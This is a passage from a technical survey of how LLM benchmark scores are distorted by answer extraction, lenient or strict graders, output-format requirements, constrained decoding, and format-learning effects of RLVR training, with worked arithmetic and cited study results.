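*xFinder* (2024) reports an average extraction accuracy of 93.42% for its 500-million-parameter xFinder model, compared with 74.38% for regular expressions in the best evaluation framework it tested. Molfese and colleagues found with their 18 patterns that regular expressions can do much better when they suit the prompt.

xFinder often names an option when an output has no clear answer. Molfese and colleagues' readers found 29 such outputs among the 250 written with reasoning. If xFinder picked one of four options at random for all 29, about seven would be right by chance, adding 2.9 points to the score. The gain would be larger if xFinder chose the option that the unfinished reasoning favored. Average extraction accuracy doesn't reveal this problem because it counts inventing an answer and overlooking one as the same kind of error.

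An extractor can also change an answer that the model did give. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of a 2024 study by Tam and colleagues, which used a second language model to extract the answers. One task was to join the last letters of several words. Models often put hyphens or spaces between the letters, and an extractor that removed them could turn an incorrect output into a correct one. Removing a hyphen is harmless normalization if the task tests whether a model can identify the letters, but if it tests whether the model can produce an exact string, the extractor has corrected the model's error.

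Nguyen and colleagues' own results suggest that such changes can matter. They extracted answers from the same solutions in three ways: with a rule that looks for "answer is:", with a larger model, and by having the original model add its answer in JSON under constrained decoding. On the last-letter task, the rule found an answer in 99% of Qwen3.5-4B's outputs and gave a score of 81.6%. The larger model's extraction gave 84.1% and the JSON step 88.4%. Reading the remaining 1% of outputs could add only about one point, so most of the gain must come from outputs in which the rule had found an answer that didn't match the reference. The rule may have extracted some of these answers incorrectly, and the extra step may have changed others. The paper does not separate the two effects, although it attributes part of the JSON gain to an "auto-correcting effect".

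The changes don't always help. In one GSM8K output, the model concluded the answer was $52,500 but wrote "52" in the JSON field. The correct answer was 25,000, so either answer would have been marked wrong. In Tam and colleagues' logs for a medical diagnosis task, the extractor sometimes added an introductory phrase to a correct diagnosis, which made it harder to match.

### A judge that accepted half the wrong answers

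*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge's scores with human marks. Ten open models answered questions in six languages, including questions from MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU. M-Prometheus-14B, an open multilingual judge, scored each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as correct. Five of the paper's authors marked a sample without seeing the judge's scores.

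On the multiple-choice responses, the judge marked 66.0% correct and the humans 37.9%. The judge rejected only 52.6% of the responses that the humans marked wrong, so its false-credit rate f was 0.474. The accounting formula then gives the share of correct answers it credited:

r = (0.660 − 0.621 × 0.474) / 0.379 ≈ 0.96

False credit added about 29 points to the score and missed credit removed about one.

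Part of this difference arises because the human reviewers also failed responses that chose the right option but justified it incorrectly, which many benchmarks would accept. Still, the judge accepted 55 responses that chose a wrong option. About half of the roughly 300 sampled responses chose the right option, so the judge accepted more than a third of those that chose a wrong one.

The judge's errors would also have changed the study's conclusions. When Yeom and colleagues compared option letters directly, accuracy was 0.198 higher on English questions than on Hindi ones. With the judge's labels, the gap was 0.038. If the judge had accepted right answers at the same rate (r) in both languages, and wrong answers at the same rate (f), the gap would have been multiplied by r − f, or about 0.49, which gives about 0.10. The rates must therefore have differed, probably because the judge accepted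 wrong answers more often on Hindi questions. The study used the direct comparison for its MMMLU results.

The same judge was too strict on the study's two free-text benchmarks, where its scores were 5.7 and 7.7 points below the human scores. Evidence about a judge's reliability or the direction of its errors may not apply to other types of question.

### Test sets for graders

Two research groups have built test sets for graders, and both named theirs VerifyBench. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 1,000 questions with one correct and one wrong answer written by language models. At least two people checked every answer. A grader that accepted or rejected every answer would be right 50% of the time. The last column of the table covers a separate set of difficult cases.

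| Grader | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | All | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 83.6 | 72.0 | 19.4 | 8.6 | 45.9 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 70.6 | 77.0 | 72.4 | 73.1 | 43.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.8 | 77.8 | 88.4 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 90.2 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 94.0 | 99.0 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 71.8 |

Math-Verify's 8.6% accuracy on text is far below the 50% it would get by rejecting every answer. When the library could not parse an answer, the study probably counted that as a grading error, whether the answer was right or wrong. The judges could also compare each answer with a reference. Without the reference, another judge, Llama-4-Scout, fell from 90.0% to 74.0% accuracy.

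For the hard set, Yan and colleagues had 18 open models write about 1.45 million answers and five strong judges grade them. People then marked a sample of the answers on which the judges split three to two. Of the final 1,000 answers, 709 were wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would score 70.9%, almost as much as GPT-4o. The set contains only disputed answers, so these scores can't be used to estimate how often judges err on ordinary outputs. But the share of wrong answers suggests that when good judges disagree about an answer, it is more likely to be wrong than right. Yan and colleagues attribute the excess of wrong answers to larger models tending to accept them.

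*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 3,989 university- or competition-level questions from mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Human experts judged 45% of the model QwQ-32B's answers correct. They marked an answer wrong if the model derived the right result but gave a different final answer. A judge that reads the whole solution could easily give credit in such cases.

The best fine-tuned grader, xVerify-9B-C, read only the boxed answers and was 96.5% accurate in chemistry and 89.1% accurate overall. With about equal numbers of questions per subject, the published figures imply about 79% in mathematics. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned graders tended to reject correct answers in unusual forms, while general-purpose models accepted more varied forms but were more likely to credit wrong answers. A grader's own output also needs parsing. The study limited some graders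 to eight tokens and recorded zero for any whose output contained no verdict.

### Why false credit matters most on hard benchmarks

The accounting formula shows when a small false-credit rate becomes a serious problem. If a grader credits every correct answer and 2% of the wrong ones, a model with true accuracy a gets a score of S = a + 0.02(1 − a).

| True accuracy | Score | Share of credited answers that are wrong |
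|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 66% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 28% |
| 20% | 21.6% | 7% |
| 50% | 51.0% | 2% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 0.2% |

If a lenient grader marks 2% of wrong answers correct, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 90.2%, but a model with a true accuracy of 1% scores about 3%. False credit therefore distorts scores most on new benchmarks that models can barely solve. Marking correct answers wrong, by contrast, lowers scores most when accuracy is high.

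Rankings among low-scoring models are unreliable for the same reason. A model that solves 1% of the problems scores 6.0% if the grader accepts 5% of its wrong answers. That puts it ahead of a model that solves 4% and scores 5.0% because the grader accepts only 1% of its wrong answers.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest way to avoid crediting wrong answers is to accept none when the output is ambiguous. For MMLU-Redux, *Probing Memes in LLMs* takes the last letter that follows the word "answer". If a letter is marked only weakly, such as by bold type, the program accepts it only when there is exactly one match. This avoids choosing between conflicting letters, but a model that bolds both a rejected option and its final answer gets no credit. The study of South Asian music sends ties to a person, which recovers such answers but takes more labor.

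With a clear prompt, a narrow fallback may lose very few answers. Yeom and colleagues' fallback accepts a lone letter only if it fills the whole first line. It recovered 4.3% of 345,600 responses and left 1.5% unread. All 14 recovered letters in the hand-marked sample were right, although the team settled on the rule after it had finished marking.

If a language model has to interpret replies that a simple parser can't, the evaluator can limit what that model sees. *M-GATE* (2026) is a multilingual benchmark in which models judge whether sentences are grammatical. Any reply that doesn't begin with "yes" or "no" goes to Claude Haiku 4.5, which sees only the reply and so can't answer the question itself. Haiku handled fewer than 2% of the responses, and the paper reports no errors in about 50 cases checked per language.

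If a random sample of 50 cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Because the fallback handles so few responses, even that rate would change the score by only about 0.12 points. Evaluators can provide a simpler bound by publishing how often the fallback runs. In *SSMNBench* (2026), a test of image understanding, the fallback ran on 0.08% of one model's outputs and 0.00% of the other 16 models', so it can't have affected the results noticeably.

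When a judge grades every answer, a sample of 50 is too small to show that its error rate is below 1%, which takes about 300 cases without an error. To measure false credit, those cases should be answers that people have marked wrong, so if most answers are right, people must mark many more than 300. The marking may also have to be repeated. Yeom and colleagues had to discard 108 human marks when they regenerated one model's responses after their review, because the model had used up its token limit on reasoning.

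Another option is to give credit only if two graders both accept the answer. Suppose each accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent. Both then accept 0.95² = 90.25% of correct answers and 0.05² = 0.25% of wrong ones.

| True accuracy | Score with one grader | Score when both must accept |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.8% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 81.3% |

This nearly removes the distortion on the hard benchmark but more than doubles it on the easy one. Having a person mark the answers on which the graders disagree would avoid the extra missed credit. In this example, that person would have to mark 95 of every 1,000 answers.

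The calculation assumes that the two judges' errors are independent, which is doubtful for language models because they may accept the same wrong answers. If the second judge accepts every wrong answer the first accepts, the false-credit rate stays at 5%. Pairing a judge with a rule-based grader is probably safer because they fail for different reasons, but the rule-based grader also rejects some correct answers, which leaves more for people to check.

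## Experiments that change the format the model is asked for

To separate a format tax from a format artifact, an experimenter gives one model the same questions twice, for example once with no format requirement and once with a request for JSON, and compares the scores. Let a₁ and a₂ be the model's true accuracy in free text and in the required format, and r₁ and r₂ the shares of correct answers that the grader credits in each. If the grader gives no false credit, the difference in scores is

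a₁r₁ − a₂r₂ = r₂(a₁ − a₂) + a₁(r₁ − r₂)

The first term comes from the format tax. The second is a format artifact, which disappears when the grader reads both formats equally well (r₁ = r₂).

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that their first grader did not meet this condition. The program extracted answers to MATH-500 and compared them symbolically, but missed more correct answers in structured outputs than in free text. When they replaced it with an LLM judge, the average loss from structured formats fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points. The scores by format below come from their counts for ten models run without constrained decoding, with the difference from free text in parentheses.

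| Format | Graded by program | Graded by LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 80.3 | 83.5 |
| JSON | 74.4 (−5.9) | 78.7 (−4.8) |
| XML | 74.8 (−5.5) | 79.5 (−4.0) |
| LaTeX | 73.9 (−6.4) | 79.6 (−3.9) |
| Markdown | 71.9 (−8.4) | 82.3 (−1.2) |

Markdown appears to lower scores the most of any format when the program grades the answers, but it lowers them the least when the judge does. The team inspected disagreements between the two by hand and attributes them to parsing failures. However, it reports no error rate for the judge, so some of the answers that only the judge marked correct could be wrong.

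### What constrained decoding does

An evaluator can ask for a format in the prompt, enforce it with constrained decoding, or do both. At each step, constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the grammar and scales up the probabilities of the others:

p′(token) = p(token) / Z

where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens.

Suppose a grammar restricts an answer to decimal numbers, and without it the model would write 3/4 nine times in ten and 0.75 once in ten. Nine times in ten, the model still starts with "3", but the grammar then forbids the slash, so the model has to write some other number that starts with 3. A better method would sample only among complete outputs that fit the grammar, and would always give 0.75. Doing this exactly is intractable, so researchers have developed approximations.

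Whether the constraint lowers the score in this example depends on the grader, because a strict one would have rejected 3/4 anyway. Z is never greater than 1, so the constraint never lowers the probability of an output that already fits the grammar. If the prompt and sampling settings stay the same, adding the constraint therefore can't lower the expected score from a grader that accepts only outputs that fit the grammar. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) makes a similar argument for cases where the prompt, the grammar and the grader all expect the same format. In its experiments with matched prompts, constrained decoding consistently beat unconstrained decoding, although reasoning inside JSON could still do worse than reasoning in free text.

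A lenient grader would have accepted 3/4 as correct, so scores under that grader can fall when outputs are constrained. The drop can't exceed the share of unconstrained outputs that were correct but broke the grammar, because every other correct output is at least as likely under the constraint as without it.

### The dispute of 2024

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the argument over whether requiring a particular output format lowers scores. It tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3-8B. The models answered in free text, in JSON, XML or YAML at the prompt's request, in JSON mode (a setting that makes the model return JSON), or in free text that they then converted. Stricter formats generally lowered scores on reasoning tasks. On classification tasks, JSON mode was competitive and sometimes better, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers.

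The order of the fields caused part of the loss. In JSON mode, every GPT-3.5 Turbo response to the last-letter task put the answer before the reasoning, so the model answered without first working through the problem.

Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors were not the main cause of the lower scores, and some of their results support this. On the last-letter task, only 0.15% of Llama-3-8B's JSON outputs failed to parse, yet it scored 38 points lower than in free text. But on GSM8K, Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 87.0% with a general request for JSON to 23.4% with a specific schema (a list of required fields). Since 60% of its JSON outputs on that benchmark failed to parse, parsing errors could account for most of the drop.

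The best-known reply came in November 2024 from .txt, a company that develops software for constrained decoding and so has a commercial interest in the question. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt points out that a JSON-mode prompt for Llama-3-8B told the model to "use the tool" without describing the tool, the fields or even JSON, while the free-text prompt did specify its format. A second language model also extracted the free-text answers and sometimes altered them. One saved set of outputs scored 35% when a strict pattern was used to extract the answers, 57% with the second model, and 61% with a few patterns that Kurt wrote after reading the failures.

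In Kurt's rerun, which used the same JSON prompt in both conditions, Llama-3-8B scored 73% on the last-letter task without the constraint and 77% with it. The test has only 150 questions, so this gain of six answers could be chance. Both scores are far above the original JSON-mode result of less than 10%, which shows that a bad prompt caused much of that collapse. But the rerun covers only one small model and can't rule out a smaller drop in other models' scores.

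### The request and the constraint

Two studies from 2026 measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it, and reached opposite conclusions. *The Format Tax* tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four smaller or cheaper closed ones on MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. It compared free text with requests for four formats, with and without a grammar that enforced them. The schemas were simple, with a reasoning field followed by an answer field, and the token limit was 8,192.

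The request lowered the open models' accuracy by about four points on average, and the constraint lowered it by another 1.6. The effect was statistically significant in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those the request alone was enough to produce it. Examples and explicit schemas in the prompt did not remove the loss. On writing tasks, LaTeX lowered Qwen3-32B's quality score by 6.8 points, and by 7.8 when the judge saw the prose without the markup, so the judge was not simply penalizing LaTeX commands.

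Averaged over tasks and formats, asking for a format raised the scores of three of the four closed models. GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast each gained 2.5 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2, while the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2. Enforcing the format did more harm. With enforced XML on MATH-500, GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points because it filled the fields with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem, instead of working out the answer. The team suspects that OpenAI had trained it on structured output mainly in JSON.

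Verma tested three open models on 200 GSM8K questions with five random seeds and thinking mode off. In this experiment, the constraint caused most of the drop in scores.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Loss from constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 | 25.3 |

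The request raised two models' scores and lowered the third's by 3.4 points. Verma describes the gpt-oss result as noisy. The gains may partly reflect easier parsing, since changing only the extraction rule had moved Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score by 36 points in his earlier test.

In the first run, Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% in free text, although it normally scores above 90%. Verma had left thinking mode on in that condition, and the token limit cut off the reasoning before the model gave an answer. Without a known score for comparison, this error could have been mistaken for a large effect of format.

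### Claude Haiku and the token limit

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports much larger losses, including for a closed model that did well in *The Format Tax*. On 100 of the hardest MATH problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% when it reasoned freely and 52.5% when it had to return JSON, a loss of 36.2 points. The 1,774-character JSON prompt required an account of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a verification, and the answer.

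Fan then raised the token limit:

| Condition | Token limit | Outputs cut off | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 2,048 | 0% | 88.7 |
| JSON | 2,048 | 49% | 52.5 |
| JSON | 4,096 | 9% | 81.7 |
| JSON | 8,192 | 2% | 84.0 |

Raising the limit recovered 31.5 of the 36.2 points. Fan reports no parse failures in any condition, but the grader falls back on the last number in the output, so it would extract something from almost any truncated solution. Of the 49 outputs that hit the lowest limit, 45 counted as wrong.

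GPT-4o-mini's loss has a different cause. Its score fell from 62.3% to 34.3% with JSON, although none of its outputs hit the token limit, and raising the limit to 8,192 hardly helped. Fan also tested a prompt that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose, and the model scored 53.7%. About 9 of the 28 points lost were therefore due to the longer, more detailed instructions, and 19 to having to put the analysis into JSON.

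GPT-4o-mini scored lower when it had less room to reason. In one comparison, it scored 60% with free reasoning, 51% in OpenAI's JSON mode without a detailed schema, 34% with the long schema, and 10% when Fan forced it to answer through a function call, the interface that agents use to operate tools. There it wrote only the call's arguments, with no free reasoning before them. When the call was optional, it usually answered without calling the function and scored 57%. GPT-4o showed a similar effect with short schemas, scoring 17.0% when the JSON had only an answer field and 58.7% when it also had a reasoning field.

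Fan's results for the strongest models are less certain than the paper's conclusion suggests. Fan concludes that formatting and reasoning compete for a limited capacity, so weaker models suffer and stronger ones don't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% with the long schema in one experiment, but 60% and 63% when Fan repeated it later, while its scores in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the change to Anthropic's servers and keeps the first figure. Even if the servers were the cause, the drop occurred only with the most demanding format, so a user of the later service would have seen a loss of about 30 points. For Claude Opus 4.7, JSON lowered the score on 133 AIME problems from 96.2% to 91.0%. The model solved ten problems only with free reasoning and three only in JSON, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

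### Why the results disagree

Two models appear in more than one of these studies, which helps narrow down the causes. Haiku 4.5 gained about a point on MATH-500 when *The Format Tax* asked for JSON, but lost 36.2 points in Fan's experiment, which used harder problems, a longer schema and a quarter of the token limit. With equal limits of 8,192 tokens, the loss in Fan's experiment shrinks to 4.7 points, so truncation caused most of the difference between the two results.

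Qwen3-8B gained 4.2 points when asked for JSON in Verma's experiment but lost 9.1 on MATH-500 in *The Format Tax*. One likely reason for the difference is the difficulty of the problems. GSM8K is easy for current models, and Fan found no significant effect of format on it for any of the four models tested. The prompts and graders also differed.

The disagreement about the constraint is smaller than the headline averages suggest. Verma tested only JSON on mathematics. In *The Format Tax*, the six open models lost an average of 6.6 points on MATH-500 from the request for JSON and a further 4.3 from the constraint. SmolLM3-3B, the smallest, lost 11.9 and 10.9 points. The loss from the constraint looked minor in the headline averages because they included other tasks and formats, some of which the constraint helped.

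The bound on lenient grading suggests an explanation for the outlier, Llama-3.1-8B's 25.3-point loss. If Verma used the same prompt and sampling settings with and without the constraint, at least a quarter of the model's unconstrained outputs must have been correct but outside the grammar. Llama may have reasoned in plain text before writing its JSON, which the grammar would have prevented. Verma's chapter doesn't give the schema, so it is unclear whether the JSON had a field for reasoning. Anyone with the saved unconstrained outputs could check this by running them through the grammar and counting the correct answers it rejects.

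The choice of strict or lenient grading can reverse the apparent effect of a format constraint. In *The Format Tax*, the constraint raised the share of outputs in the required format from 55.7% to 92.2%, while lenient accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. If correctness and valid format were independent, strict accuracy would have been about 0.557 × 0.573 = 32% without the constraint and 0.922 × 0.557 = 51% with it. The same outputs would then show a gain of about 19 points under strict grading and a loss of 1.6 points under lenient grading.

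To settle the question, an experimenter would need to vary these conditions separately on the same models. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Haiku 4.5 would be good choices because their published results are the hardest to reconcile. Each model would answer easy and hard problems in free text, with a format request, and with the same request plus a grammar where the provider allows one. Within each format, one schema would have only an answer field, one would add a reasoning field before the answer, and one would use Fan's long list of fields. A prose prompt asking for the same content would separate the effect of longer instructions from that of the format. The token limit would have to be high enough that almost no outputs reach it, and people would grade a sample from every format by hand to check the grader.

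If asking for the format causes the loss, the loss should appear even without the constraint and persist when the model has a reasoning field and ample tokens. If the loss comes from having less room to reason, it should occur mainly with the answer-only schema and with grammars that block text before the JSON. The experiment would also need more questions than Fan used. If 20% of answers change between right and wrong when the format changes, detecting a four-point loss with 80% power takes about 1,000 questions. With 100 questions, only losses of about 12 points or more could be detected reliably.

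An experiment should also run each condition twice, because models change their answers even when the format stays the same. *The Format Tax* reports that 24.1% of the answers that were correct in free text became wrong after the format request. This is about 15% of all answers, but average accuracy fell by only about four points, so roughly 11% must have changed from wrong to right. The study sampled one answer per question at a temperature of 1, which adds considerable randomness, so many of these changes would probably have occurred without the format request.

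### Reasoning first and formatting second

All these explanations suggest letting the model finish reasoning before it has to follow the format. *The Format Tax* tested this with two calls, the first to answer in free text and the second to rewrite that answer in the required format. Compared with doing both at once, this significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened two. Switching on thinking mode, which gives the model a separate space to reason, improved 43 but worsened 11.

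The clearest evidence comes from MATH-500, where the two-call scores were within about three points of the free-text scores for all six open models. On GPQA-Diamond, OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, scored 8 points higher after reformatting than in its original free text. That gain is suspicious because rewriting an answer shouldn't make it more accurate. The second call may have changed some answers, or put correct ones where the extraction rule could find them. With thinking mode on, the smaller OLMo-3-7B gained 15 points. Its free-text score had fallen from 43.3% to 31.8% when thinking was switched on, which suggests that the token limit had cut off many outputs and that the second call let the model finish.

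Fan tested a single prompt that tells the model to think first and then write JSON. GPT-4o-mini scored 37.4% with the usual JSON prompt, 56.7% with this one and 59.6% with free reasoning, so the change recovered 87% of the loss. Haiku 4.5 recovered about 80%, but a higher token limit had helped it about as much. GPT-4o-mini's result is better evidence that the order matters, because truncation hadn't affected it.

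Nguyen and colleagues do the same within a single generation. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, which starts constrained decoding. This avoids a second call, which in *The Format Tax* roughly doubles the number of tokens. Evaluators who use either method should check that the formatting step hasn't changed the answer.

### Shorter answers and reworded prompts

A format change can also seem to improve a model when it only makes the answers easier to extract. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, asked eight models to leave articles, prepositions and other short words out of their answers. On the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, the score of Google's Gemma-4-E4B rose from 36.5% to 71.9%, but the share of its answers that could be parsed also rose, from 49% to 88%.

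If the extractor made no errors on the answers it parsed, Gemma's true accuracy was between 36.5% and 87.3% with full sentences and between 71.9% and 84.0% in the clipped style. The first range contains the second, so we can't tell from these scores whether the clipped style helped. Among parsed answers, accuracy was about 74% with full sentences and 82% in the clipped style. Adeyemi and colleagues attribute much of the apparent gain to the extractor working better on shorter answers. Truncation may also have contributed, because the baseline prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in full sentences with a limit of only 400 tokens.

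They therefore report a gain over the baseline only if the baseline parse rate is at least 0.95. Of their 80 combinations of model, dataset and condition, 45 fell below this threshold. The rule removes the worst cases, but a parse rate of 0.95 still leaves 5% of outputs unparsed. GPT-4o's gain of 4.1 points on GSM8K in the clipped style met the threshold, but better parsing could in principle explain all of it. The rule also applies only to gains, although a low parse rate in either condition can hide a loss.

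Rewording a prompt is usually a smaller change than requiring a new format. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond across different prompts and temperatures, a spread about as large as the variation between repeated runs with the same setup. The prompts in public use differ mainly in how they ask for the final letter, so the model can still reason first. But with only 198 questions, these scores have standard errors of about three points. The test could easily have missed a loss as large as the one *The Format Tax* found in open models.

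## Reinforcement learning gains that come from answer format

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can change how a model writes its answers even when the prompt stays the same. RLVR trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. The program rewards a correct final answer only if it can extract that answer from the output, so the model learns to put its answers where the program can extract them. If a benchmark's grader extracts answers from the same place, the trained model's score goes up even if it solves no more problems than before.

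### How a reward teaches a format

Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of outputs for each problem, the grader gives each output a reward, and the algorithm computes an advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely.

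Suppose the model writes eight outputs, six of them correct, but puts only three of the correct answers in `\boxed{}`. A grader that accepts only boxed answers gives those three outputs a reward of 1 and the other five 0. The three rewarded outputs get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five get −0.77. Three of those five are correct, but training discourages them as strongly as the two wrong ones. If all eight outputs are correct and only four have a box, the model can learn nothing from the problem except to use the box.

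A model that solves 60% of the problems both before and after training can still score higher after training. If the share of its correct answers that a strict grader can parse rises from 50% to 95%, its score rises from 30% to 57%.

### Scoring the same outputs twice

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured this effect on already released models. A base model and its RLVR-trained successor answered the same questions, and several extraction rules scored the saved outputs. On one ARC-Challenge question, the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." Its successor ended with a sentence containing `\boxed{B}`. Both answers are correct, but a rule that reads only boxed answers credits only the successor's.

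A pair qualified only if developers trained the second model directly from a public base model by RLVR, with no supervised fine-tuning or distillation (training on another model's outputs) in between. Those steps can also teach a format, which would have confounded the comparison. Twelve candidates did not meet this requirement. The main study covers seven pairs of models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered up to 500 questions per benchmark under two prompts, one asking for a boxed letter and one with no added format request.

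Four of the five extraction rules come from public code and can parse multiple-choice answers. The fifth is Lyu's own and treats boxed and unboxed answers the same way. The table shows the gain measured with each rule on the same ARC-Challenge outputs from Qwen2.5-7B and its successor.

| Source of the rule | Where it looks | Gain from training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark | Last box | +30.6 |
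| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Last box; if there is none, it returns the whole response | +30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Last box or a stated answer, then a letter in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | The words "Answer:" and a letter | −1.8 |
| Lyu | A box, "answer is", "Answer:", a letter alone on a line, or "option" and a letter | +9.8 |

Lyu defines the format gain as the gain under a public rule minus the gain under the fixed rule. Here it is 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain. The true share is probably higher, because the fixed rule extracted no answer from 56 of the base model's 500 outputs but from only 7 of the trained model's. When language models graded the outputs for 80 of these questions, they rated both the base and trained models 90% accurate.

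The study pools results on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, which lie outside the mathematics the models had trained on. To be included, a result needed a reported gain whose 95% interval had a lower end of at least 2 points. The fixed rule also had to parse at least 50% of each model's answers, with the two rates no more than 20 points apart. Forty-six results from four model pairs qualified. Their average gain was 22.5 points under the public rules and 4.0 under the fixed rule, so 82% of the gain came from format (95% interval 77% to 87%).

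This happens because the trained models box their answers more often. Among outputs with a readable answer, 58.3% of the trained models' contained a box, compared with 26.6% of the base models'. Truncation doesn't explain the gap, which is wider (81.9% against 34.7%) on questions where neither model reached the token limit.

To check the fixed rule, two Claude models read 2,720 of the responses without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled their disagreements. Their readings put the format share at 77%. The sample is too small to tell whether that differs from 82%, and no person has read the responses.

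### How far the 82% applies

Graders that look for a boxed answer first account for nearly 98% of the pooled gain behind the estimate, and their developers don't use them on these benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math's rule, which goes on to look for a letter in the text, gives a format share of 56%. The estimate also pools only clearly positive gains, which favors results that format has inflated. Including every non-zero result gives a share of 75%.

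The share also depends on the prompt. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and one of its successors on MMLU, it was 88% and 86% under the study's two prompts but 31% in a pilot with a different system message. In the pilot, the base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its outputs, compared with 24% for the trained model. Much of the pilot's gain came from giving readable answers more often, which counts as a real improvement under the fixed rule.

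The result also failed to hold for the one larger pair with enough data, Qwen2.5-32B and a successor trained with a recipe called DAPO. Its format share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model already boxed 99.2% of its answers when the prompt asked for boxes, and the trained model boxed only 14.8% when the prompt didn't ask, so training moved few answers into boxes. The pair differs from the others in size, training recipe and laboratory, and a single pair can't show which difference matters.

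None of this measures the format gain in published scores, but one comparison is suggestive. The developers of SimpleRL-Zoo, the release that supplied three of the four pooled pairs, reported MMLU scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training. Lyu scored new outputs from the same two models under the prompt that asks for a box:

| Scores | Base | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by SimpleRL-Zoo | 38.0 | 56.6 | +18.6 |
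| New outputs, box only | 24.0 | 55.8 | +31.8 |
| New outputs, fixed rule | 53.6 | 57.4 | +3.8 |

The trained model scores about the same in all three rows, while the base model's score varies by 30 points. We would expect this if the published gain included a large format gain. But the published evaluation used a different prompt and random sampling, and its script derives from Qwen2.5-Math's. Scoring the new outputs with Qwen2.5-Math's rule gives a loss of 12.2 points. We would need the original outputs to determine how much of the published 18.6-point gain comes from format.

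### A model that became harder to read

RLVR doesn't always move answers to where graders look. Lyu also ran a pilot on Llama-3.1-8B and its SimpleRL-Zoo successor, with 50 questions each from ARC-Challenge and MMLU. The fixed rule's parse rate fell from 90% to 68% on ARC-Challenge and from 70% to 38% on MMLU. The five rules disagree about whether training helped:

| Rule | Change after training (points) | 95% interval |
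|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | −19 | −31 to −8 |
| simple-evals | −19 | −30 to −8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | −16 | −28 to −5 |
| MATH (box only) | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | +5 | +1 to +10 |

Scores under the MATH rule did not change because neither model wrote a box that the rule could read. The gain in the last row is a scoring artifact. When Open-Reasoner-Zero's rule finds no box, it returns the whole response, and the study compares only the first character with the correct letter, so a response that begins with "Answer" counts as option A.

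The fixed rule read 80 of the base model's outputs, of which 59 were correct, and 53 of the trained model's, of which 40 were correct. On the outputs the rule could read, the trained model was therefore no less accurate than the base model (75.5% against 73.8%). If the rule made no mistakes on those outputs, the base model's true accuracy lies between 59% and 79% and the trained model's between 40% and 87%, so training could have lowered accuracy by as much as 39 points or raised it by as much as 28. The confidence intervals in the table are much narrower because they cover only the choice of questions, not reading errors. The pair did not meet the study's readability conditions and isn't part of the 82%.

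### Random rewards and a low baseline

An earlier dispute was about mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards that carried little or no information about the right answer. One reward was assigned at random, another was given for any non-empty `\boxed{}`, whatever it contained, and a third was given for matching a wrong answer that the model itself had often produced. All three raised the model's MATH-500 score above its starting 49.4%.

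Chandak, Goel and Prabhu responded to an early version of this work in an essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025). They compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning with scores from official releases and standardized evaluations. In most of the papers the starting scores were much too low, and in several the trained model did worse than the properly evaluated base model.

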